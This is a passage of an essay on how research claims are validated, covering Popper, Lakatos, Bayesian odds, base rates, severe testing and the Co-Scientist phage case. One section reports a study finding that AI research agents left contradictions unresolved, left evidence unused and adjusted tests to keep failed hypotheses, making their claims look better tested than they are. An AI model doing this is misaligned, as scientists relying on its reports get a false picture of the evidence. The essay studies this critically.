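Laboratories need not test every rescue. They can set aside a claim that has failed and give untested claims priority over its rescued version. Some rescues are also quick to check. For example, a freezer's temperature log may already show whether the batch spoiled. But setting a claim aside to save time does not show that it is false.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, thought we should judge a whole series of theories rather than a single rescue. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that a research programme has a stable "hard core" and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that scientists may change. A change is progress if it predicts something new, and the programme as a whole succeeds if observation confirms some of these predictions. A programme degenerates if its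 defenders only adjust the belt to fit results they already have. By this standard the Neptune rescue succeeded. The Vulcan rescue also predicted something new, but observation never confirmed it.

Lakatos's criterion does not reduce the need for tests, because finding out whether a new prediction is correct takes a test. It also sets no deadline. Astronomers could reasonably keep looking for Vulcan for years, and Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme might recover. Paul Feyerabend, a critic of all fixed rules of method, objected that a standard without a time limit never obliges anyone to give up. Still, a laboratory can count how many of a system's rescued claims lead to successful new predictions. If the system has rescued its claims 40 times and none of the rescues has led to one, the laboratory has a reason to use its next test elsewhere.

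### Whether AI agents revise their claims

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined whether research agents give up hypotheses when the evidence goes against them. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to discover something unknown by choosing its own experiments, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample in a simulated laboratory. Each agent combined one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with one of two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools.

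To study the reasoning, the researchers took 626 records of what agents wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and marked how they were connected. The researchers then searched for patterns, such as a hypothesis that the agent replaced after contrary evidence. Overall, the agent revised a hypothesis in this way in 26% of records, left at least one piece of evidence unused in 68%, and never tested at least one of its hypotheses in 53%. Only 7% contained several independent tests of one hypothesis. The models differed considerably:

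| Share of records in which the agent … | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left some hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| kept a hypothesis and adjusted the tests | 13% | 17% | 4% |

The 26% is a share of all the records, including those of agents whose first hypothesis was right and who had nothing to revise, so it does not mean that agents ignored a refutation in the other 74%. The share of unresolved contradictions, between 8% and 24%, is a more direct sign of the fault that Popper warned against. An agent that gathers more evidence also has more chances to leave some of it unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used tools the most, did worst on the measure of unused evidence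 although it revised its hypotheses most often.

The labels are probably good but not beyond doubt. In a sample of 25 records, human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but the model had already proposed them, which makes it easier for a reviewer to miss what the model overlooked. An agent may also consider evidence without writing that it did. Human scientists leave results unused too, and the researchers did not give them the same tasks for comparison.

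The last row of the table is a small-scale example of Duhem's problem. Ríos-García and colleagues list the pattern twice, once as a productive habit and once as a breakdown they call ad hoc rescue. Both descriptions can be right, because changing the test is sensible if the test was faulty and evasive if it wasn't, and we can't tell which from the pattern of labels.

The scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. On the tasks that called for hypotheses, agents improved only when they were shown nearly all of an earlier successful run, not just its first steps. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

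Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way such agents reason cannot justify the knowledge they produce. Popper would have said this of any source, human or artificial. The findings are more damaging if the agent also does the testing. A scientist who reads that a hypothesis survived three tests assumes that whoever ran them would have reported a failure. If an agent ignores contrary results, its claims may look corroborated when they are not.

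### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Suppose that an agent tests its claims honestly and discards every one that fails. The survivor may still be false, because other claims would have passed the same tests. This is known as the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Say that doses of 1, 2 and 3 milligrams of a compound reduce scarring by 10%, 20% and 30%. The obvious hypothesis is that the reduction is 10*x* per cent at a dose of *x* milligrams. But for any number *c*, the formula

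10*x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

fits the three results equally well. With *c* = −5, it predicts a reduction of 10% at 4 milligrams, where the straight line predicts 40%. A test at 4 milligrams could refute one or both, but multiplying the extra term by (*x* − 4) produces a new set of rivals that agree on all four doses. Popper preferred the straight line because simpler hypotheses are easier to refute, but being easy to refute is no sign of being true.

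A common reply is that these rivals are artificial and no pharmacologist would take them seriously. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added in 1991 that later tests may separate rivals that no test can separate today, as instruments improve and scientists learn more about the auxiliary assumptions. These replies work well against rivals that someone can state.

Testing can lead to the truth by elimination only if the truth is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from history that it often wasn't. Nineteenth-century theorists of heredity, for instance, failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position with their own fundamental theories.

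Critics reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may have made science more conservative. Scientific realists object that parts of successful theories often survive, as much of Newton's mechanics does as an approximation within relativity. The argument also probably does not apply to every claim. Nineteenth-century biologists misunderstood heredity, which is a weak reason to doubt that a certain compound blocks a certain enzyme, although it may be a reason to doubt a theory of why the enzyme matters in a disease.

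A fast source of hypotheses could help here. If an agent proposes 50 explanations where a research group would have thought of four, the true one is more likely to be among them, and an explanation that survives fair testing against the rest deserves more confidence. But the group would then have 50 explanations to test, and some of the previously unconceived alternatives would go untested. The proposals would also have to differ from what people already think, because 50 variations on a familiar idea would do little to answer Stanford's argument. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, who built a research agent called Denario, report that it had difficulty proposing new research questions, and they worry that such agents will favour ideas in line with the literature they were trained on.

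### Why act on a corroborated claim

Doctors have to choose treatments even while this question is unsettled. Almost everyone would choose a compound that has survived five severe tests over one that has had none, but if corroboration is only a report on past performance, it is hard to justify that choice. At a colloquium in London in 1965, the American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon put the problem to Popper's school as a dilemma: either science relies on induction after all, or it has no predictive content.

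*Salmon on rational prediction* (2020), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, quotes Salmon's central argument. Popper advised people to base their predictions on the best-tested theory, while insisting that testing has no bearing on the future. When pressed, he answered that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon could not see how such a discussion could make it rational to prefer one prediction to another if, by Popper's own account, it has no predictive import.

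Popperians have offered several answers. John Watkins replied that science can guide prediction without inductive reasoning, and Popper endorsed his reply. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (Critical Rationalism, 2010) points out that Salmon did not refute Popper's case against induction. It adds that the belief in a world with regularities is itself a conjecture, which people may keep as long as it withstands criticism. David Miller, a former assistant of Popper's, argued that a choice can be rational without supporting reasons, as long as there is no good objection to the chosen option.

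Miller's answer works best when every other option has failed. If four of five treatments have failed their tests, there is an objection to each of the four. His answer is much weaker when the alternatives are a large number of untested claims, because nobody has found an objection to those either. If "nobody has tested it" counts as an objection, then passing tests counts in a claim's favour when someone is predicting what a treatment will do, which Popper denied. The same problem arises with the two dose formulas, because both survived the same three tests and a doctor considering a dose of 4 milligrams needs to know which to trust. Salmon seems to have the stronger argument on this question. In 1974 Popper allowed that his position might have a "whiff" of inductivism.

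### Closeness to truth

Around 1960, Popper added the idea of "verisimilitude", or closeness to the truth, to his theory. He wanted to be able to say that science makes progress even when it replaces one false theory with another. Newton's theory is false, but it seems closer to the truth than Kepler's. Popper defined verisimilitude by a theory's logical consequences. The true consequences are its truth-content, and the false ones are its falsity-content. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more truth-content and no more falsity-content, or less falsity-content and no less truth-content. Popper thought that passing tests a rival had failed may be a good indication that a theory is closer to the truth. This would link corroboration to truth after all, which is where the "whiff" of inductivism in his theory came from.

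In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory.

- Suppose *A* has gained a truth *t*, which *B* does not imply. Since *A* is false, it also implies some falsehood *f*. It therefore implies "*t* and *f*", which is false. *B* does not imply this, because it does not imply *t*. So *A* has gained a falsehood as well.
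- Suppose instead that *A* has shed a falsehood *g*, which *B* implies. *A* still implies some falsehood *f*. The statement "if *f*, then *g*" counts as true in logic, because *f* is false. *B* implies it, because *B* implies *g*. *A* does not, since together with *f* it would give *g* back. So *A* has lost a truth as well.

Either way, *A* fails Popper's condition. He had also suggested a numerical measure, in which the verisimilitude of a theory *a* is the size of its truth-content minus the size of its falsity-content:

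*Vs*(*a*) = *Ct*<sub>T</sub>(*a*) − *Ct*<sub>F</sub>(*a*)

Tichý raised separate objections to this. Later philosophers have mostly started by ranking theories by how closely the situations they allow resemble the actual one. Miller objected that restating the theories in different vocabulary can reverse such rankings, and there is still no agreed definition.

Some comparisons of closeness to the truth still make sense despite the proof. If a compound reduces scarring by 20%, an estimate of 23% is closer than one of 60%, and this is clear without a theory of verisimilitude. The difficulty arises with theories that make many claims, some right and some wrong. Even a perfect definition of closeness would leave open the question of how anyone knows that one theory is closer to the truth than another. Popper's answer to that question was that he did not know, and could only guess and then criticise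 his guess.

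## The view that tests can make a claim probable enough

Contrary to Popper, Bayesians hold that surviving tests often makes a claim probable, and that nobody should ask more of a test. They represent a person's confidence in a claim as a probability, which the person revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A test can raise the probability to any level short of certainty, and people can decide how high it must be for what they want to do.

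### How much a pass is worth

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

odds after the test = odds before the test × *P*(result if the claim is true) / *P*(result if the claim is false)

Suppose a test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A pass is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 16. A claim that starts at even odds (1 to 1) moves to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Less promising claims need more passes:

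| Odds before testing | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| 1 to 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% | 80% | 98.5% |

A failed test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A claim that starts at even odds and fails once is still 17% probable, and a later pass would raise it to 77%. This method counts a failed prediction less heavily against a claim than Popper's does. The test fails 20% of true claims, perhaps because of a spoiled batch or a wrong dose, and the formula accounts for that without anyone having to decide which assumption was at fault. A laboratory that required four passes in a row would reject 59% of the true claims it tested.

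Popper did not accept that any of this was inductive support. *Bayesianism II* (Easwaran, 2011) discusses an argument that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. Let *H* be the claim and *E* the test result. *H* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "*H* or *E*" and "*H* or not *E*". *E* implies the first statement, so Popper and Miller took the second to be the part of *H* that goes beyond the evidence. But *E* can never raise the probability of "*H* or not *E*". In the even-odds example, a pass lowers it from 97.5% to 94%. The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that "*H* or not *E*" is the part of *H* that goes beyond the evidence. And for a doctor who wants to know whether *H* is true, its probability has still risen from 50% to 94%.

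### Tests that share an error

Multiplying by 16 for every pass assumes that the tests are independent, so that a false claim that passed one test is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the next. Repeats of the same experiment often violate this assumption. For example, some inactive compounds glow by themselves, and a test that uses light to detect activity may pass them every time.

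Suppose that 1% of false claims concern such glowing compounds and always pass, and that the other false claims pass independently, just often enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, four passes then give a probability of about 4% instead of 98.5%. Further repeats could not raise it above about 5%, because the glowing compounds pass every time. Two passes on a different kind of test, one that doesn't use light, would raise the probability from 4% to 91%. So a laboratory that can run only a few tests should usually use different kinds.

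### What fast production does to validated claims

Because the value of a pass depends on the odds beforehand, it depends on the base rate of the source. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this to whole fields of research. Let *R* be the number of true relationships that scientists in a field test for every false one, α the false-positive rate, and β the share of true relationships that a study misses. The share of positive findings that are true is then

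PPV = (1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

where PPV stands for "positive predictive value". This is Bayes' theorem again: for every α false claims that pass, (1 − β)*R* true ones do. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the PPV is 94% when *R* is 1 and 14% when *R* is 1/100. Ioannidis's own example is a search through 100,000 genetic variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study can detect 60% of these, a variant that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has only about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. He concluded that the more relationships a field tests, and the less carefully scientists select them beforehand, the less likely its findings are to be true.

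Fast production lowers the value of validation if the additional claims are worse than the earlier ones and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose a research group used to produce 500 claims a year, half of them true. It adopts a system that produces 9,500 more, of which 1% are true. Although the tests and the original 500 claims are as good as before, the base rate falls from 50% to about 3.5%, and the probability that a claim that passes one test is true falls from 94% to 36%.

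When fewer claims are true, it also takes more tests to validate a true one. Laboratories that can run 500 tests a year could put about 474 claims with 1 to 1,000 odds of being true through up to four rounds, dropping each claim as soon as it failed. They would validate a true claim about once every five years. If the claims started at even odds and had to pass only one test, the same 500 tests would validate about 200 true claims a year, along with 12 or 13 false ones.

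A better generator could instead raise the base rate. Going from 1 true claim per 100 false ones to 1 per 10 would raise the probability that a claim is true after passing one test from 14% to 62%, the same gain as cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. In the small sample of Kosmos's interpretations, scientists judged 11 of 19 accurate. If the same share of its new hypotheses were true, a hypothesis that passed one test would be 96% likely to be true. Generating claims faster therefore need not make validated claims less trustworthy, but judging how trustworthy they are requires an estimate of the base rate.

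Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know such probabilities in advance. He also noted that Ioannidis relied on published studies to argue that most published studies are wrong. His objection about base rates is strongest for a field's first attempts at a question and weaker for a system that has already made thousands of claims, since a laboratory can test a random sample of them.

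Ioannidis also included a term for bias, *u*, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment that reused his title, agreed that false findings were more common than many people suspected but called his proof partly circular. In their view, his model weakened the evidence so much that no study, however good, could provide more than modest support. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that even without chance errors, bias puts a ceiling on the PPV of *R*/(*R* + *u*). With *R* at 1/100 and *u* at 0.1, the ceiling is 9%, however large the study. The glowing compounds imposed a ceiling for the same reason. But the size of *u* is an assumption, so a pessimistic conclusion that depends on a large *u* needs evidence that *u* is that large.

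The formula also treats every relationship as either true or false. A drug that reduces scarring by 0.2% has an effect, but one too small to matter to patients. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* replaced the two categories with a range of effect sizes. Bias, small studies and unlikely hypotheses still produced many false positives in its simulations.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accepted Ioannidis's conclusion about single studies but showed that replication raises the PPV considerably, as the table of repeated passes would suggest. They also cited a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

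### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects this whole way of judging tests. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, argue that base rates and the PPV are irrelevant to whether a test provides good evidence. As Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, puts it, finding highly probable claims and finding well-tested ones are different goals. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two conditions for a claim *H* to pass a severe test with some data:

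- The data agree with *H*.
- If *H* were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with *H* less well.

Mayo and Spanos, unlike Popper, infer a claim that survives such a test, on the grounds that the test would probably have exposed an error if there were one. They accept that showing a test can do this takes inductive reasoning.

The severity of a test depends on the exact claim being tested. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, imagines a random sample of 2,000 births, 50.3% of them boys. A standard test would accept the hypothesis that boys make up no more than half of all births. But the weaker claim that they make up at most 50.1% passes with a severity of only 0.43, because such a sample would be common even if the claim were slightly false. "At most 51%" passes with 0.73, and "at most 52%" with 0.94. The data therefore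 give good grounds for the 52% claim but poor grounds for the 50.1% claim, even though the test "accepted" the stronger claim of 50%. They do not rule out the usual human ratio of about 105 boys to 100 girls, which is 51.2% boys.

The disagreement with Bayesians is clearest in an example that Mayo debated for years with the philosopher Peter Achinstein and describes in the blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014). A student, Isaac, scores very highly on a set of tests. Almost every student who is ready for college would score that well, but only 5% of those who are not ready would. Isaac comes from Fewready Town, where one student in a thousand is ready. A Bayesian who uses that figure as the starting probability concludes that Isaac has about a 2% chance of being ready. Mayo concludes that his scores are good evidence that he is ready, because he would probably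 have scored lower if he weren't.

She has two main objections to the Bayesian verdict. First, one in a thousand is the probability that a student drawn at random from the town is ready, and she denies that it is therefore the probability that Isaac is ready. Second, the calculation makes it practically impossible for these tests to show that anyone from Fewready is ready, while a student with identical scores from a town with better schools would count as ready. Declaring every student in Fewready unready would be right 99.9% of the time but would give no information about Isaac.

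Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, finds that critics have misread Mayo on one point. If a person picked at random from a population where one in a thousand has a disease tests positive, Mayo accepts the calculation that gives a 2% chance of disease. She objects to such calculations only when no known random process produced the case. Dethier thinks her arguments will persuade few committed Bayesians, but he also sees why people might want more than a high probability. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets, any given ticket will almost certainly lose, but many philosophers deny that its owner knows it will lose, since she would believe the same thing if it were the winner. A severe test is supposed to provide the sensitivity to the truth that her belief lacks.

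Dethier also points out that, on the Bayesian account, Isaac seems to have little reason to take the test, since it can hardly change the verdict. That is true of a single test, but several tests could change it. If the test passes 95% of students who are ready, a second independent pass would raise Isaac's chance of being ready from about 2% to 27%, and a third would raise it to 87%.

If a system's record is known, a claim that a laboratory picks at random from its output is more like the disease case than like Isaac's. If 10,000 claims were all false, about 500 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and someone deciding whether to rely on those 500 would need to know the base rate. Mayo can reply that picking the passes out of a large batch makes the test less severe, which is the problem of multiple testing. Her account is more useful for judging what a particular experiment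 showed about a particular claim, especially if the claim is unlike anything the system has produced before.

### What happens in the long run

Bayesians often defend their method by its long-run results. A theorem Joseph Doob proved around 1950 implies that, as evidence accumulates, a Bayesian's probability for a claim will approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) states the exception, a set of data sequences to which the Bayesian gives probability 0. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar result for claims in a rich formal language, including laws that combine "for every" with "there is". Their result requires that any two possible worlds eventually differ in what people would observe. For example, tossing a coin forever can reveal its bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

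The problem with "probability 0" is that the probability is the Bayesian's own. Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that she will converge to the truth, but she never will if the coin is fair. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, calls this a kind of arrogance that the theory makes compulsory. He grants that Bayesians who give some probability to every range of possible biases are practically guaranteed to find a coin's true bias. But for a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, typical starting probabilities lead to failure for typical hypotheses. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, replied with "modest" probabilities that allow for failure, though *Deceptive Credences* argues that these are not modest.

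Formal learning theory does not require starting probabilities. It is the study of whether some method would reach the right answer on every possible sequence of observations. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold began this work in the 1960s, and philosophers including Kevin Kelly developed it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who sees a black raven and guesses that all ravens are black. If she keeps to this guess unless she sees a raven of another colour, she will end up with the right answer about the ravens she observes. A sceptic who waits for proof will never answer if every raven observed is black.

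Some claims that tests can neither verify nor refute can also be settled this way. Suppose either all but a finite number of swans are white or all but a finite number are black. Any number of black swans might be exceptions, so no set of sightings can show which is true. But an observer who changes her answer whenever more than 70% of the swans she has seen are the other colour will eventually stop changing it, and her final answer will be right.

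It is a theorem that a method can settle a question in this sense exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". The list may be infinite, but it must be possible to number its items 1, 2, 3 and so on. "All but finitely many swans are white" qualifies, since it means that at most one swan is not white, or at most two are not, and so on. Belot uses an example that does not qualify, in which someone reveals the binary digits of a number one at a time and the question is whether the number is rational, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. "It is irrational" is not equivalent to any such list, so no method is guaranteed to settle the question, yet a Bayesian would give probability 1 to her own success in settling it.

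### Why a guarantee needs a deadline

Even where these guarantees hold, the learner may be unable to tell when she has reached the final answer. The ornithologist's hundredth black raven looks no different from her tenth. In *Language identification in the limit*, Gold contrasted this kind of success with two stricter kinds, in which the learner must either announce when she has reached the right answer or reach it within a number of steps fixed beforehand. Someone who wants to use a validated claim usually needs something closer to these stricter kinds.

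The lag argument is about how many truths remain unsettled at a given date. That number can keep growing even if laboratories eventually settle every claim, as Tristram Shandy's backlog did. The theorems also assume unlimited observations for each question, while the laboratories have one test for every 20 claims.

Wesley Salmon objected similarly that a method can converge in the long run and still behave absurdly in the short run. It could accept every claim for the first million observations and only then start using what has been observed. Learning theorists reply that a good method should also change its answer as few times as possible. The ornithologist has to change hers at most once. Someone who had seen only black ravens but insisted that one of another colour would turn up might have to change twice. This requirement rules out many absurd methods, but it still allows a method to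 delay using the evidence.

Answering the lag argument requires a rate of convergence, meaning a number of observations that is enough to get within a given distance of the truth. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) studies when a computer could calculate such a rate. The calculation is easy for the example of the test with known error rates. Counting both passes and failures, each test typically multiplies the odds on a true claim by about 6.7, so a true claim that starts at 1 to 1,000 typically needs about six tests to reach 99%. If every claim got six tests, 500 tests a year would cover 83 claims, and the other 9,917 would have to wait. Knowing the rate allows us to predict how long the wait will be, but only more or better tests, or fewer and better claims, would shorten it.

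Severe testing has the same problem. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that if scientists keep the same severity threshold for every sample size, their verdicts do not converge to the truth, so they have to raise the threshold as the sample grows.

### Starting probabilities and missing alternatives

Two laboratories can agree on a test result and still disagree about the claim. If one starts at even odds and the other at 1 to 1,000, a single passed test raises their probabilities to 94% and 1.6%. After four passes they are at 99.998% and 98.5%, and for most purposes the disagreement no longer matters. Bayesians say that the starting probabilities "wash out". But this takes repeated tests of the same claim, which laboratories don't have the capacity to run when claims arrive quickly, so the starting probabilities matter most where checking is furthest behind.

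Popper argued that every universal law starts at probability 0, because it covers infinitely many cases and could fail in any of them. No amount of testing can raise a probability of 0. His conclusion follows if the cases are independent, but a Bayesian can treat them as connected and give the law a small positive probability, though it is hard to say how small. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes choosing starting probabilities partly by the conclusions they lead to, and treats convergence to the truth as a basic requirement. This excludes some bad choices but still allows the two laboratories to start with probabilities as far apart as theirs were.

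A system's track record offers a firmer starting probability, but a claim belongs to many groups, which can have different success rates. For example, 40% of a system's claims might have turned out true overall, but only 5% of those about liver disease and 60% of those derived from a known mechanism. A new claim that belongs to both of these smaller groups could reasonably start at any of the three figures, and there may be too few earlier claims of exactly that kind to supply a better one.

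Alternatives that nobody has thought of cause trouble in a different part of Bayes' theorem, the probability of a pass if the claim is false. The philosopher Abner Shimony called the leftover possibility the "catch-all" hypothesis. Suppose that a claim starts at 49%, its known rivals together start at 49%, and an unknown rival that would pass every test starts at 2%. Passing more tests can never raise the claim's probability above about 96%. If the unknown rival starts at 20% instead, and the claim and its known rivals at 40% each, the ceiling is about 67%. Nobody can calculate the right figure, because that requires knowing what the unknown rival predicts.

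Some Bayesians assign no definite probability to the catch-all, or transfer part of its probability to each new hypothesis that someone proposes. They can then compare a claim with its known rivals, whether or not the truth is among them.

Mayo faces the same difficulty, because her second condition depends on what would probably have happened if the claim were false. If a claim about the percentage of newborns who are boys is false, some other percentage is correct. But a general theory of heredity or gravity can be false in countless ways, some of which would lead to the same test results. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, examines whether severe testing can work for such theories. One option is to test a theory piece by piece and accept only the pieces that pass, such as a specific value for how much the sun bends starlight. Scientists can test these pieces severely,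 but the rest of the theory remains untested.

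## How many claims existing data can validate

The lag argument would be much weaker if existing data could take the place of new experiments. This would work only if old data can support a new claim at all, and if people can reuse the same data without making them unreliable for testing further claims.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians seem unable to count known facts as evidence. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists regard this as some of the best early evidence for the theory. But by Bayes' theorem, a result raises a theory's probability only if the result is more probable when the theory is true than when it is false. If everyone is already certain of the drift, its probability is 1 in both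 cases, so it can't raise the theory's probability.

Allowing for uncertainty in the measurement does not help much. If astronomers were 99.9% sure of the drift, it could raise the probability of the theory by about a tenth of one per cent at most. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein had learned the logical fact that his theory implies the drift, and that this made the theory more probable. That fits Einstein well, but not a student who hears about the theory and its consequence for Mercury in the same lecture. Colin Howson proposed asking how probable the theory would be for someone who knew everything else but not the drift. It can be hard to say what such a person would believe, since removing one belief usually changes others. Still, many Bayesians accept some version of this answer. They measure support by how much more probable *E* is if *H* is true than if it is false, judged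 as if *E* were not yet known, so it makes no difference when anyone learned *E*.

Tests against an archive often avoid the problem, because people can record data without knowing what the data show. A hospital may hold the records of 4,000 patients although nobody has counted how many of those on a certain drug relapsed. When a researcher does count them, she learns something new, and the result can change her confidence in a claim as much as a new experiment would.

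### Claims made to fit the data

Another worry about old data is that someone may have designed the claim to fit them. John Maynard Keynes thought that this was irrelevant because only the logical relation between the data and the hypothesis mattered, not which came first. If two scientists propose the same formula, one before seeing the data and one after, it would be odd to say that the data support it much better for the first scientist than for the second.

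The British philosopher John Worrall disagrees, holding that data support a theory fully only if they are use-novel, meaning that nobody used them to build it. In the earlier dose formula, 10*x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), setting *c* to −5 would fit a measured reduction of 10% at 4 milligrams. But whatever the result had been, some value of *c* would have fitted it. The measurement shows which value is right if a formula of this kind is true, but gives no reason to think that one is. Mercury's drift, by contrast, was use-novel for general relativity. Einstein had hoped to explain it since 1907, but his theory contains no constant he could have adjusted to get the right figure.

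The data used to build a claim can sometimes also establish it. If someone weighs twenty mice and reports their average weight, the measurements establish that average. Mayo, the philosopher of severe testing, gives a similar example about the average test score of a class. She asks whether the method would have produced a good fit even if the claim were false.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained the advantage of prediction in terms of overfitting, which happens when a formula fits the chance variations in a data set in addition to the underlying pattern. They imagined two scientists, Penny Predictor, who fits her theory to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who fits hers to all of it. If nobody knows how they worked, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, since an overfitted theory would probably have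 failed on the remaining data, whereas Annie's good fit gives no such reason. But if Annie's notebook shows that she guarded against needless complexity, her theory may be the better one, because she used more data to build it. Keynes can accept all of this, because it treats successful prediction as a sign of good method and not as additional support in itself.

When a claim comes from a language model trained on much of the scientific literature, any published result may have shaped it. There is no notebook to inspect, and the model's own account of the claim's origin is unreliable. One precaution is to use only recent data. *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* describes a benchmark in which models predict the results of studies published after March 2025, later than their training data. This precaution is weaker when an agent can search the web or a new study largely repeats an old one.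 Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, propose storing each piece of knowledge with its sources, the agent and model that produced it, and the observations that support it. Such a record could show what an agent looked up, but not what its model had learned in training.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist was the agent that matched José Penadés's unpublished hypothesis in two days, and the case shows how hard it can be to say what counts as use-novel. Penadés studies phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a capsid, or head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular bacteria. Most of these islands take both parts from a phage, but one family makes its own capsids but no tails. His team wanted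 to know how members of this family had got into so many species, given that a phage tail usually fits only one species or even one strain.

In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa explained that Costa had first asked Co-Scientist a different question, how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another. It returned five hypotheses, and checking even the best of them would have taken many months. So Penadés suggested a question that his laboratory had already answered by experiment, which meant that checking Co-Scientist's answer took little more than reading it. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's finding that the islands use the tails of many different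 phages.

The experiments appear in He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. The team found that a strain of *Klebsiella* released capsids that contained the island's DNA but had no tails, so they could not infect anything. They then altered phages of another bacterium, *E. coli*, to produce tails but no capsids, and mixed these tails with the *Klebsiella* capsids. The capsids joined the tails and could inject their DNA into other species, depending on the tail.

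These results already existed when Co-Scientist made its claim, and they were use-novel. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, the team had withheld them because of a pending patent, and the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references.

But published work already contained much of the answer. In *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023) had reported that these islands make their own capsids and need only tails from a phage. They had also reported that related islands occur in very different bacteria, and suggested an unusually broad range of hosts as one possible explanation. Penadés was a senior author, and the later experiments build on this paper, so Co-Scientist very probably had its findings. Schmidt, Faith and Secor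 also described the theft of tails in *PICI thieves* (2023), a commentary in the same issue. Biologists had long known that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages other than the one that had activated the island, including phages of other species.

That step looks short in hindsight, but Penadés said his team had missed it for years because they assumed that whatever leaves the cell is already a complete, infective particle. Co-Scientist did not explicitly correct this assumption. Its answer left out that cells release tailless capsids, which then meet free tails outside the cell, but it did point to two proteins that turned out to affect which tails a capsid can use. Penadés said that many of the new ideas in his paper were absent from the system's output but that the final picture was right.

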